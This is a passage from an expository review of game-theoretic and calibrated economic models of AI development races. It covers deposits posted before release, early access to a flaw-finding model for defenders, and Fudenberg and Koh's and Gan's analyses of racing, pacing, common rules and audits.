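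The paper defends the assumption by describing a race already under way. It cites a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose whether to race at all and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, since players in a stag hunt stay cautious only while each trusts the other to wait. The model does not measure how much real developers trust each other. It also leaves out the extra safety research that a delay would allow, since it compares the two payoffs at a single moment.

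The racing threshold also depends on the winner taking almost the entire prize. In the example, giving the second mover a third of the prize raises the racing threshold to 33.3, the same as the planner's, so the suicide region disappears. If a disaster costs 1,000, the second mover needs about 48 per cent. An equal split always removes the reason to be first. The paper therefore recommends windfall clauses like those that Bova and colleagues studied. It justifies giving the second mover a share near zero in the model by arguing that the first AGI would give its owner dominance in every field. That claim concerns a future technology and doesn't describe ordinary model releases so far, after which Google was able to catch up.

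The harm must also be irreversible and shared. If a failed release hurt only the developer responsible, who could then withdraw the system, its rival would gain by waiting, as in Choi and colleagues' model. The paper also predicts that even a survivable disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, because the size of the damage cancels out. But the probability of damage does not cancel out completely, since a developer collects the prize only if its system works. If an accident lowered both players' estimates of the chance that their systems were safe from 90 to 50 per cent, the racing threshold in the example would rise from 11.1 to 20.

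### Capital posted before release

The disaster no longer cancels out if the first mover has something extra to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that a developer deposit capital before it deploys, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, a security whose investors can lose money if a specified event occurs. The developer would get the money back after a safe deployment, but would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The developer has to deposit the money in advance because nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

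In the paper's formula, a deposit P raises the racing threshold to (I + (1 − π)P)/((1 − 2S)π). When the winner takes everything, this equals the planner's threshold if P is 2D, twice the disaster's cost to each player. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, that deposit is 200. A deposit of 100 would still help, raising the threshold from 11.1 to 22.2.

The paper acknowledges that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin. It describes the rule as more useful for severe disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

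However, in the formula a developer loses the deposit only if its system is unsafe, while under the proposed rule anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it. Because that loss is certain, a much smaller deposit would be enough. In the example, 20 would have the same effect as the formula's 200. That makes the proposal more affordable, but it requires a certifier who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. A developer that expected total dominance might also accept the loss, which is why the paper combines deposits with sharing the prize.

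### Giving defenders access first

In the models so far, everyone receives a new system at the same time, but a developer can also release it in stages. Staged release matters most for systems that find weaknesses in software, because the same skill helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Security researchers have long dealt with a similar problem by telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it later, usually after 90 days.

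*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release decision as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and announces how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. The lab can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both.

The defender and the attacker then work on the same few software flaws for up to 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can then use the exploit every week, but it does less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also identify the flaw by studying a shipped patch. The chance that each step succeeds in a given week depends on the AI model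 in use.

Nobody has measured these probabilities directly. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results and other evidence to five copies of GPT-5.1, each told to answer as a different kind of security expert, and averaged their estimates. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the average estimates were a 31 per cent weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26 per cent chance of turning it into an exploit. For its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, they were 22 and 14 per cent.

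A step with a 26 per cent chance of success each week takes just under four weeks on average, so these estimates give a rough idea of whether the attacker or the defender finishes first. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to produce an exploit and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually ships first.

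In the full game, the defender benefits little when both sides get better models. When both move from GPT-4o, the weakest model in the comparison, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's expected loss falls from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is the damage from a week's attack on unpatched software. If the defender uses Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the loss drops to 9.5. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable their models are overall.

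They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete and to AI not making users install patches any faster. The result also depends on which skills the panel thinks have improved. By the same rough arithmetic, a defender with GPT-4o would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, slightly before an attacker with GPT-4o had an exploit. The attacker finishes first only with the newer models, which the panel judged to boost exploit-writing more than patching.

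For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice is to give the defender exclusive access for 24 weeks if there are two flaws, or 12 weeks if there is one. Landolt and colleagues also varied the panel's estimates at random. For each of four successive model upgrades, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials. That range reflects disagreement among five versions of the same language model, which could all share the same mistake.

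### The lab's cost of delay

The lab in this game wants to protect the defender, but it loses money each week it delays public release. Since there are no public data on this cost, Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and used 0.05 a week for their main result. The 24-week window follows from that assumed cost.

Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week window saves the defender 3.48, while the lab loses 1.2. If the lab lost more than about 0.145 per week of delay, it would prefer immediate release to a 24-week window, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile. The best window gets shorter as the weekly loss rises, because the lab stops waiting once it would lose more from another week than the defender would save.

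The lab also counts the defender's losses as fully as its own, which is generous for a company. A lab that gave those losses only a third of that weight would value the 24-week window at 1.16 but lose 1.2 by waiting, so it would rather release at once than wait that long. Some of the loss from delay falls on society, since ordinary users go without a useful model. But to the extent that the lab cares more about its own revenue than about other people's security, it will choose a window that is too short.

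Anthropic's actual release resembled the game in its first stage. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic said it had not released the model publicly because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse.

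On 9 June, at most ten weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. This was much sooner than the 24 weeks in the calibrated game, but the public did not get everything the partners had. The public version, Fable 5, passed risky requests about hacking to a weaker model, while a small group of vetted users received a version with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has kept that division, and offers the latest version only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. If the safeguards work, the company can sell the model widely while defenders keep their lead. Landolt and colleagues leave this option for future work.

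Commercial pressure may have affected the release date. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The timing is consistent with a high cost of delay, but equally consistent with the company having finished its safeguards.

The effect of the head start is less clear. By 22 May, the maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day window. Five months into the programme, however, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8 per cent of the findings. The game has at most three flaws and enough people to fix them. When the same volunteers must handle thousands of reports, each week of early access may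 protect less software than the model predicts, and defenders may need a longer head start.

The size of the gap is also in dispute. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and he criticises Anthropic for not publishing the details that would let others check. Mozilla's experience suggests a large improvement over Opus 4.6, but both are Anthropic models. If attackers could already get similar results from another developer's model, withholding Mythos would have given defenders little advantage.

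Landolt and colleagues leave out competing labs, so the attacker in their game stays a generation behind for as long as the lab chooses. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. If a rival released one to everyone in week 10 of a 24-week window, waiting the remaining 14 weeks would cost the cautious lab sales and protect almost nobody. A lab that expects this has reason to plan a shorter window from the start. Two labs that would both prefer 24 weeks could each settle for less because neither can count on the other to wait.

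## Models of how fast to advance when rivals can respond

Two labs that would both prefer a 24-week window might keep to it if each could see the other waiting and respond the moment it stopped. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about firms that watch each other in this way. They ask how much restraint self-interest can produce without a regulator or a contract. In the results below, each firm learns at once what the other is doing. (Slower news makes restraint harder, and so does the fear that a rival will never stop.)

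### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide only when to stop advancing their technology. Both start at the same level and advance at the same speed. A firm that stops can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It keeps earning profit from its existing technology, but a rival that continues takes some of that profit. The hazard depends on the most advanced technology in existence and disappears once both firms have stopped, so the danger comes from developing new systems, not from using existing ones.

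Progress permanently raises a firm's profits by some percentage, but exposes all of those profits to the hazard in the meantime. Going a little further is profitable as long as the percentage rate at which progress raises profits exceeds the hazard rate.

A firm's gain from progress depends on its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the frontier, meaning the most advanced technology, ends up between two limits. The upper limit is where the firm described earlier would stop, since it always assumes that its rival will stay at its current level. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, which is their term for a firm whose rival never advanced at all.

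The proof of the ceiling works backwards. If the race has reached the ceiling and B has already stopped, A has a rival that won't advance. At the ceiling, continuing isn't worth the risk even then, so A stops too. If both firms are still active and A stops, B sees this immediately and, as the only active firm, stops for the same reason. A can therefore end the race with the two firms level. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stands still, and even then the gain isn't worth the risk. So A stops, and B reasons the same way. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

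Stopping below the ceiling fails because if one firm stopped there, its rival would continue for a while to win customers. If both tried to stop together, each would gain by stopping slightly later than the other.

The floor depends on the assumption that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less valuable in percentage terms. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never advanced.

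An earlier example had a market growing at a rate of 0.3 and a contest for market share that added 0.5 for firms that were level. One of Fudenberg and Koh's charts combines these values with a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Their formulas then give:

| Where development stops | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best point for two firms advancing in step | 0.30 | 22% |
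| Floor | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 0.80 | 78% |

In this example, there is an equilibrium in which both firms advance to the ceiling. Perfect information and the ability to respond limit the race, but the limit is far beyond the point the firms would choose together. If competition for market share is much fiercer, the firms can stop at different times. One drops out early, and the other stops short of the ceiling because it soon holds so much of the market that it would gain little by going further.

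The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at the highest level it has reached, even after both firms stop. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further. In the example, with the chart's discount rate of 0.1, preventing that rise is always worth less than 0.4, while a firm level with its rival hopes to gain 0.8 from progress. The ceiling therefore disappears, although the firms would still do best together by stopping at a hazard of 0.3. In another variant, each active firm adds to the danger, and the ceiling depends on the hazard that one firm would create alone. If two active firms create twice that hazard, they could still be racing when the combined hazard reaches 1.6.

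### Keeping pace with safety

The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down, pause and restart. Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the gap between that firm and the threshold. If the firm then pauses, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

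A firm's profit rises by a for each unit of its own capability and falls by b for each unit of its rival's. Because a is larger than b, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profit at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always advances at full speed. Under the pacing plan, two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance safely with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are far above it, waiting is not worthwhile and they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response.

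Suppose that a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and that the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5, half of a − b. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 leaves 2.5, so their future profits are worth 1/2.5, or 0.4 times their current profit per unit of time. If both race, their profits grow at 1, but a hazard of 0.8 effectively adds 0.8 to the discount rate, so their future profits are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8), or 0.357 times their current profit per unit of time.

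The paper's main theorem divides hazards into three regions. The dividing lines are at (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, which are 0.5 and 1.0 here:

- Below 0.5, the racing plan is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to 1.0, both plans are equilibria.
- Above 1.0, the pacing plan is an equilibrium and the racing plan is not.

The first cutoff comes from comparing two firms pacing with two firms racing. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by 0.5, so they are better off racing unless the hazard exceeds 0.5. The second cutoff applies to a leader on the threshold whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up growth of 1.0 from its own progress but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. The rival's progress harms the leader equally either way, so b does not affect this cutoff. At a hazard above 1.0, the leader would therefore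 slow down even though its rival keeps racing, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

(The theorem compares these two plans and doesn't rule out other equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a limit on the probability of disaster in every equilibrium, but it requires the threshold to rise at more than half the top speed of capability, just above the value used here.)

### What the ability to respond changes

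To see how much responses matter, suppose first that the firms can't respond. They start level on the threshold and choose once and for all between racing and pacing. The same formulas give these payoffs for one firm:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Races while rival paces | Paces while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.263 |
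| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.8, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once firms can respond, a firm can no longer get the 0.435 payoff for racing alone, because its rival won't keep pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses a threat called a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until one races, after which both race forever. A firm that starts racing gets 0.357 from then on instead of 0.4, so both firms keep pacing.

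A threat works only if the firms would carry it out. They would at a hazard between 0.5 and 1.0, because a firm facing a rival that always races does best to race too. Above 1.0, a leader would rather slow down than keep racing, so the threat is no longer believable. It is also no longer needed, since at a hazard of 1.2 a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would get only 0.370.

In the middle region, the firms' ability to respond to each other turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, so they may still race if neither trusts the other to slow down. A joint announcement might be enough to create that trust, because once both are pacing, neither wants to race.

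### Why low danger defeats cooperation

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm gets 0.435 if both race and 0.4 if both pace. A firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee itself 0.435 by racing. Its rival can at worst match its speed, so the rival's system is never more advanced than its own, and it faces the same hazard whatever the rival does. No threat can therefore make it pace permanently. Both firms prefer the race, so their own payoffs present no dilemma.

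"Low" means low compared with the profit from going faster. The rates are per unit of the model's time, and that unit can be any length. If a discount rate of 3 stands for 10 per cent a year, the unit is 30 years and a hazard of 0.3 is 1 per cent a year. The firms then accept about a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 years, and the chance approaches 100 per cent if they keep racing.

On the same scale, the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year. They are that low only because racing adds 1.7 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth in this example. If it added 20 points, pacing would require a hazard of at least 20 per cent a year. This assumes, as the model does, that the extra growth lasts forever. Temporary growth would be worth less, so a smaller hazard would outweigh it.

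A partial improvement in safety can therefore increase risk. Suppose two firms are pacing, and so face no hazard, when a new technique cuts the hazard above the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3. The technique makes racing attractive enough that both firms abandon pacing, and they then face a hazard of 0.3.

### Why a leader may wait

A firm that is behind has no reason to hold back, because its progress raises its profits and, as long as a rival has a more advanced system, does not add to the danger. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed will therefore lose its lead.

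The leader may still prefer to slow down. Suppose it is on the threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead, with a hazard of 0.8. It gets 0.357 per unit of its current profit by racing. If it paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both pace from then on, the leader gets 0.370. If the follower instead keeps racing after it catches up, and the leader joins in, the leader gets only 0.346, less than if it had raced from the start. Pacing gives up the lead in exchange for a safe future, and in this example that benefits the leader only if the follower also paces after catching up.

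The larger the lead, the longer the leader must wait for that cooperation and the more profit it gives up. In this example, it waits only if its lead is less than about 0.17, and otherwise races forever. At a hazard of 1.2, it waits however large its lead is. So when the danger is moderate, two developers that are nearly level are better placed to pace themselves than two that are far apart.

Whether firms will pause also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 0.8, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if the threshold can rise to their level within about 0.1 units of time, or three years on the scale above. Racing widens their lead over the threshold as fast as the threshold itself rises, so after about three years of racing from the threshold, they would no longer be willing to pause. If the firms delay, neither may want an arrangement that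 both would have kept to earlier.

### Patience and faster safety progress

Firms give up less by pacing when safety improves faster. If the threshold rises at 3/4 of capability's maximum speed instead of 1/2, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.3 is then high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, and the racing plan is no longer one at 0.8. The technique described above made it less dangerous to be ahead of the threshold, whereas faster safety progress lets firms advance more quickly without getting ahead of it.

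Faster safety progress has a limited benefit if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by k for each unit of distance. With g at 1/2, the firms can sustain permanent pacing only if k is at least about 2.9, and the racing plan remains an equilibrium until k reaches about 7.5. As the threshold's speed approaches the maximum, these figures fall only to 2 and 4. When the threshold rises fast, firms give up little speed by pacing, but racing is also less dangerous because racing firms can't get far ahead of safety.

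Patience doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows with distance, patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the late years of the race, when the danger is greatest.

However, patient firms can also cooperate in taking risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an equilibrium in which one firm races beyond the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap roles. The threat of an all-out race keeps both to the pattern. Both earn more than they would by pacing, so a bargain that firms can enforce may benefit them without being safe. The arrangement is possible when r plus the hazard is less than a. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, reducing the discount rate from 3 to 1.1 is enough.

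### How much depends on the assumptions

The firms in both papers are identical, apart from any lead that one has built up, but real developers differ in how much they would gain from speed. One result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for different profits. It shows that the threat of renewed racing sustains permanent pacing only if each firm separately prefers pacing to a race. If one firm's own-capability gain is 3 instead of 2, it will pace only when the hazard is at least 1.0. At 0.8, it races and the other firm's best response is to race too, so whether both pace depends on the firm with the most to gain.

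The same applies when firms disagree about the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows the hazard at each level of capability, which nobody does for frontier AI. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.3, the second will race. The first then expects to get 0.263 if it holds back and 0.357 if it races, so it does better by racing too.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models also learn nothing about the danger as they go, because they already know how dangerous the next step is. An earlier paper, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), models a race between two countries that gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a country can build the technology or wait until it understands it better. A country that builds can also choose a less capable version that it understands better, which is safer but less likely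 to win. Waiting therefore has a benefit for the country itself that is missing from Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Perhaps the strongest assumption is that safety improves at a fixed speed that nobody chooses. A firm can only decide how far to get ahead of the threshold. If firms had to pay for safety research themselves, each would have reason to leave it to the other, because a higher threshold protects both. The threat of renewed racing would then have to keep firms spending on safety as well as limit their speed, and spending is harder to observe from outside. A pause might also slow safety research if that research requires studying more capable systems, so the threshold would rise more slowly while the firms waited for it.

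In Gan's more detailed model of this part, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous, and it uses the same chips as capability research and customer services. Gan also separates the danger of having a system in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. *Racing to Ruin* includes only danger that ends when development stops, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the danger depends only on where the frontier is relative to safety. With both kinds of danger, slowing down means that the developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but also that they spend longer there. If safety knowledge grows too slowly, delay can increase the total danger.

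Finally, the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the harm to society would make pacing easier to sustain. Suppose that, in the example with a hazard of 0.3, the harm to outsiders grows in step with profits. A firm that treated this harm as about 60 per cent as bad as its own ruin would be indifferent between pacing and racing. If outsiders stood to lose ten times as much as the firm, as in the two-developer example at the start, the firm would need to count only about 6 per cent of their loss. Without that concern, an agreement wouldn't help, because at this hazard the two firms would rather race than pace together.

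## A calibrated estimate of how much competition speeds up research

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms would race, but they don't estimate how many months a real race might save or how much danger it might add. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates both. Gan's model takes its main inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three competing developers get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets a single research limit for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6 per cent. Most of the inputs are judgments or assumptions, so these figures are implications of the scenario, not measurements of the actual industry.

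### Research, safety knowledge and two kinds of danger

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a developer gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research (its research share), 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

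Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used for it, so quadrupling that power doubles the speed. Better models also do better research, so research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the 18-month period as at the start. Developers at full speed therefore make half of their progress in the last 3 months. A developer that halves the share of its computing power used for research finishes only about four months later, because its computing power keeps growing and it has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

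Knowledge gained from safety research protects every later system. A month of research at the 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, and a year removes about 64 per cent.

At full speed, half of the danger comes from using systems, which a slowdown prolongs, and half from training stronger ones. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the hazard at 0.0047 a month at the start of the period and 1.20 a month at the end. At that final rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a month would be about 70 per cent.

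### When another month of delay is worth it

The cumulative hazard H is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A catastrophe would wipe out everything the developers stand to gain, so each developer's expected payoff is multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, e^(−H). Reducing H by 0.01 therefore raises the expected payoff by about 1 per cent.

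Gan uses V for the amount by which H falls when all developers take one month longer. At full speed V is 8.3 per cent a month, and it gets smaller as development slows. It averages about 6.3 per cent a month as the development period lengthens from 18 to 30 months, and about 1.5 per cent a month from 30 to 69 months.

Under a common rule, all developers finish together, so delay gives none of them an advantage, and its only downside is that the payoff arrives later. If r is the monthly discount rate, the developers would jointly accept another month of delay as long as V is at least r. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so r is 0.25 per cent.

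If one of N developers slows down alone, it lowers the danger by only V/N. Its rivals benefit by the same amount, but it doesn't count their benefit when deciding whether to slow down. It also falls behind in the contest for commercial leadership.

Each developer in the contest has a basic value B, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and one developer also wins a prize Π. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early matters. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

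Suppose that B is 1 and the prize, Π, is 3. If they survive, three evenly matched developers can each expect a payoff of 2, which is their own 1 plus a one-third chance of winning 3. If one of them delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. In general, the proportional loss for one of N developers is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain, here one half.

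The developer therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the baseline, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. This is 33 times the 0.25 per cent that would be enough under a common rule. The results are:

| Three developers | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
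|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

By month 69 each developer would have almost 3,000 times its original computing power, so even a research share of 0.06 per cent would be more than everything it had at the start. The model assumes that computing power grows this fast for nearly six years even if developers hardly use it for research. That seems doubtful, because they now buy much of it for research.

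The length of the slowdown also depends on how much the developers discount the future. At 9 per cent a year instead of 3, they would jointly stop slowing down when V reached 0.75 per cent a month. By Gan's figures, that means a research share of 0.33 per cent, a takeoff period of 55 months and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule is best for the developers as a group, and the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders and the value of AI services to customers.

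The 12-month limit on delay represents foreign competition. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The three-developer model has no foreign rival, so the 69-month result makes sense only if the rule binds everyone able to compete. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and at first gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's findings. If that rival races, a monthly cap on the risk the leader may take lowers the danger from the leader's own work but raises the danger to the world, because the cap slows the leader late in the period and lets the rival catch up when systems are already very capable.

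### How much of the gap comes from the prize

Competition adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with a common rule. Gan separates two causes: the reward for speed, and each developer's disregard for the danger it creates for its rivals. Removing one cause at a time gives four cases, shown here with the value of V at which developers stop slowing down and the resulting chance of catastrophe:

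| | Developers ignore danger to rivals | Developers count danger to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize | 8.25% a month; 75% | 2.75% a month; 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% a month; 12% | 0.25% a month; 6% |

If we first remove speed's effect on the prize, the chance falls from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91 per cent. If we first make developers count the danger to their rivals, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, which leaves 27 points, or 39 per cent, for the contest. Neither order is more correct, and the contest's average share is 65 per cent.

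The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. The contest makes a month's delay cost a developer 11 times as much, and ignoring two rivals' losses triples the value of V needed to justify any given cost. Starting from the common rule, the contest alone adds 27 points of risk, and ignoring rivals' losses alone adds 6. The other 36 points arise only when both causes are present.

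However, the strength of the contest, κ, is an input that nobody has measured. Gan chose the value that makes racing developers use a research share of 50 per cent. At that share V is 8.3 per cent a month, and impatience and disregard for rivals explain only 0.75 percentage points of it. The chosen value makes the contest account for the rest, regardless of how strong commercial rivalry really is. The 18 months and the 75 per cent for racing developers are also inputs. The model's calculated results are how far a common rule would slow development and how much risk that would remove.

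The fit does support the claim that if developers knew the danger was this high and cared about surviving, they would need a strong additional reason to put half of their computing power into research. A commercial prize could be that reason, but developers might instead believe the danger is much lower.

The outcome is sensitive to κ, which measures how much arriving early matters. If κ were halved, racing developers would choose a research share of about 8 per cent and face a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it were doubled, they would put everything except the 5 per cent for safety into research, and the chance would be 81 per cent. The racing speed determines only the product of κ and π, so it is equally consistent with a large prize that depends weakly on speed and a small one that depends strongly on it.

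### More competitors, or one that holds back

Each additional developer makes the others race harder. The value of V needed to justify a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two developers to 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. With two developers, the research share is 11 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, they go as fast as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent.

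These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as more join, but the total danger still rises with each addition from one developer to five. New developers in this model bring their own computing power, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms share the same resources.

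Unilateral restraint, a slowdown by one developer that does not bind its rivals, achieves much less than a common rule:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all adopted the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last case, the developer almost stops and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent. The industry's risk falls by only 27 per cent of the amount it would fall under a common rule. If the rivals didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own systems.

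The rivals slow down a little because each now has an almost even chance of the prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. This response depends on the size of the prize. At the baseline, where the prize is exactly three times a developer's basic value, a small slowdown by one developer has almost no effect on the others. With a smaller prize, the others would speed up slightly.

A joint promise to adopt the 0.06 per cent share would fail without enforcement, because at that share each developer would gain by speeding up. This conclusion follows partly from Gan's assumption that each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so no developer can respond to a broken promise by racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of such a response can be enough to keep firms pacing themselves.

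### Safety requirements and audits

A regulator could require developers to spend more on safety without regulating their speed. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 67.5 per cent, and racing developers increase their research share from 50 to 59 per cent. With a 25 per cent safety share, they put the other 75 per cent into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on research to the 25 per cent safety share would reduce that chance to 4.1 per cent.

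Developers speed up because better protection makes each month of delay less valuable. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 per cent improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept the same speed, but they race faster, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from the larger improvements that Gan tests.

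The model probably exaggerates how much computing power companies would take away from customers. At a 25 per cent safety share, its developers leave customers none, which doesn't lower their payoffs because those exclude revenue during the takeoff period. A company that needed money from its customers would presumably leave them some. The missing revenue is also why Gan has to fix the safety share. If the developers could choose it, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety. The model therefore can't show whether competition leads companies to spend too little on safety, which is the main question in Armstrong's and Jensen's models.

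Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer is still free to choose its research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits can lower the risk if they lead companies to do more or better safety work, though faster racing would offset part of the benefit. Turning the Accord's commitments into law would still let each company choose its own speed.

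This assessment covers only how audits affect safety work. An auditor might also find a dangerous flaw and persuade a company to stop training or using an AI model, which would slow that company directly. The model used here includes neither this possibility nor an estimate of how well the audits would work.

### If everyone published their findings

The model's other way to end the race is complete openness. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all advance together, so speed would not help any of them win the prize, even though the prize would still exist.

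Publication also corrects each developer's disregard for its rivals. With three developers, extra research by one moves the whole industry forward by a third as much as the same extra research by all three, and adds a third as much danger. The developer therefore weighs danger against delay in the same proportion as the industry would, and accepts another month whenever V is at least r. The average research share falls to 0.06 per cent, the same as under the common rule, compared with 0.33 per cent if speed merely stopped affecting the prize.

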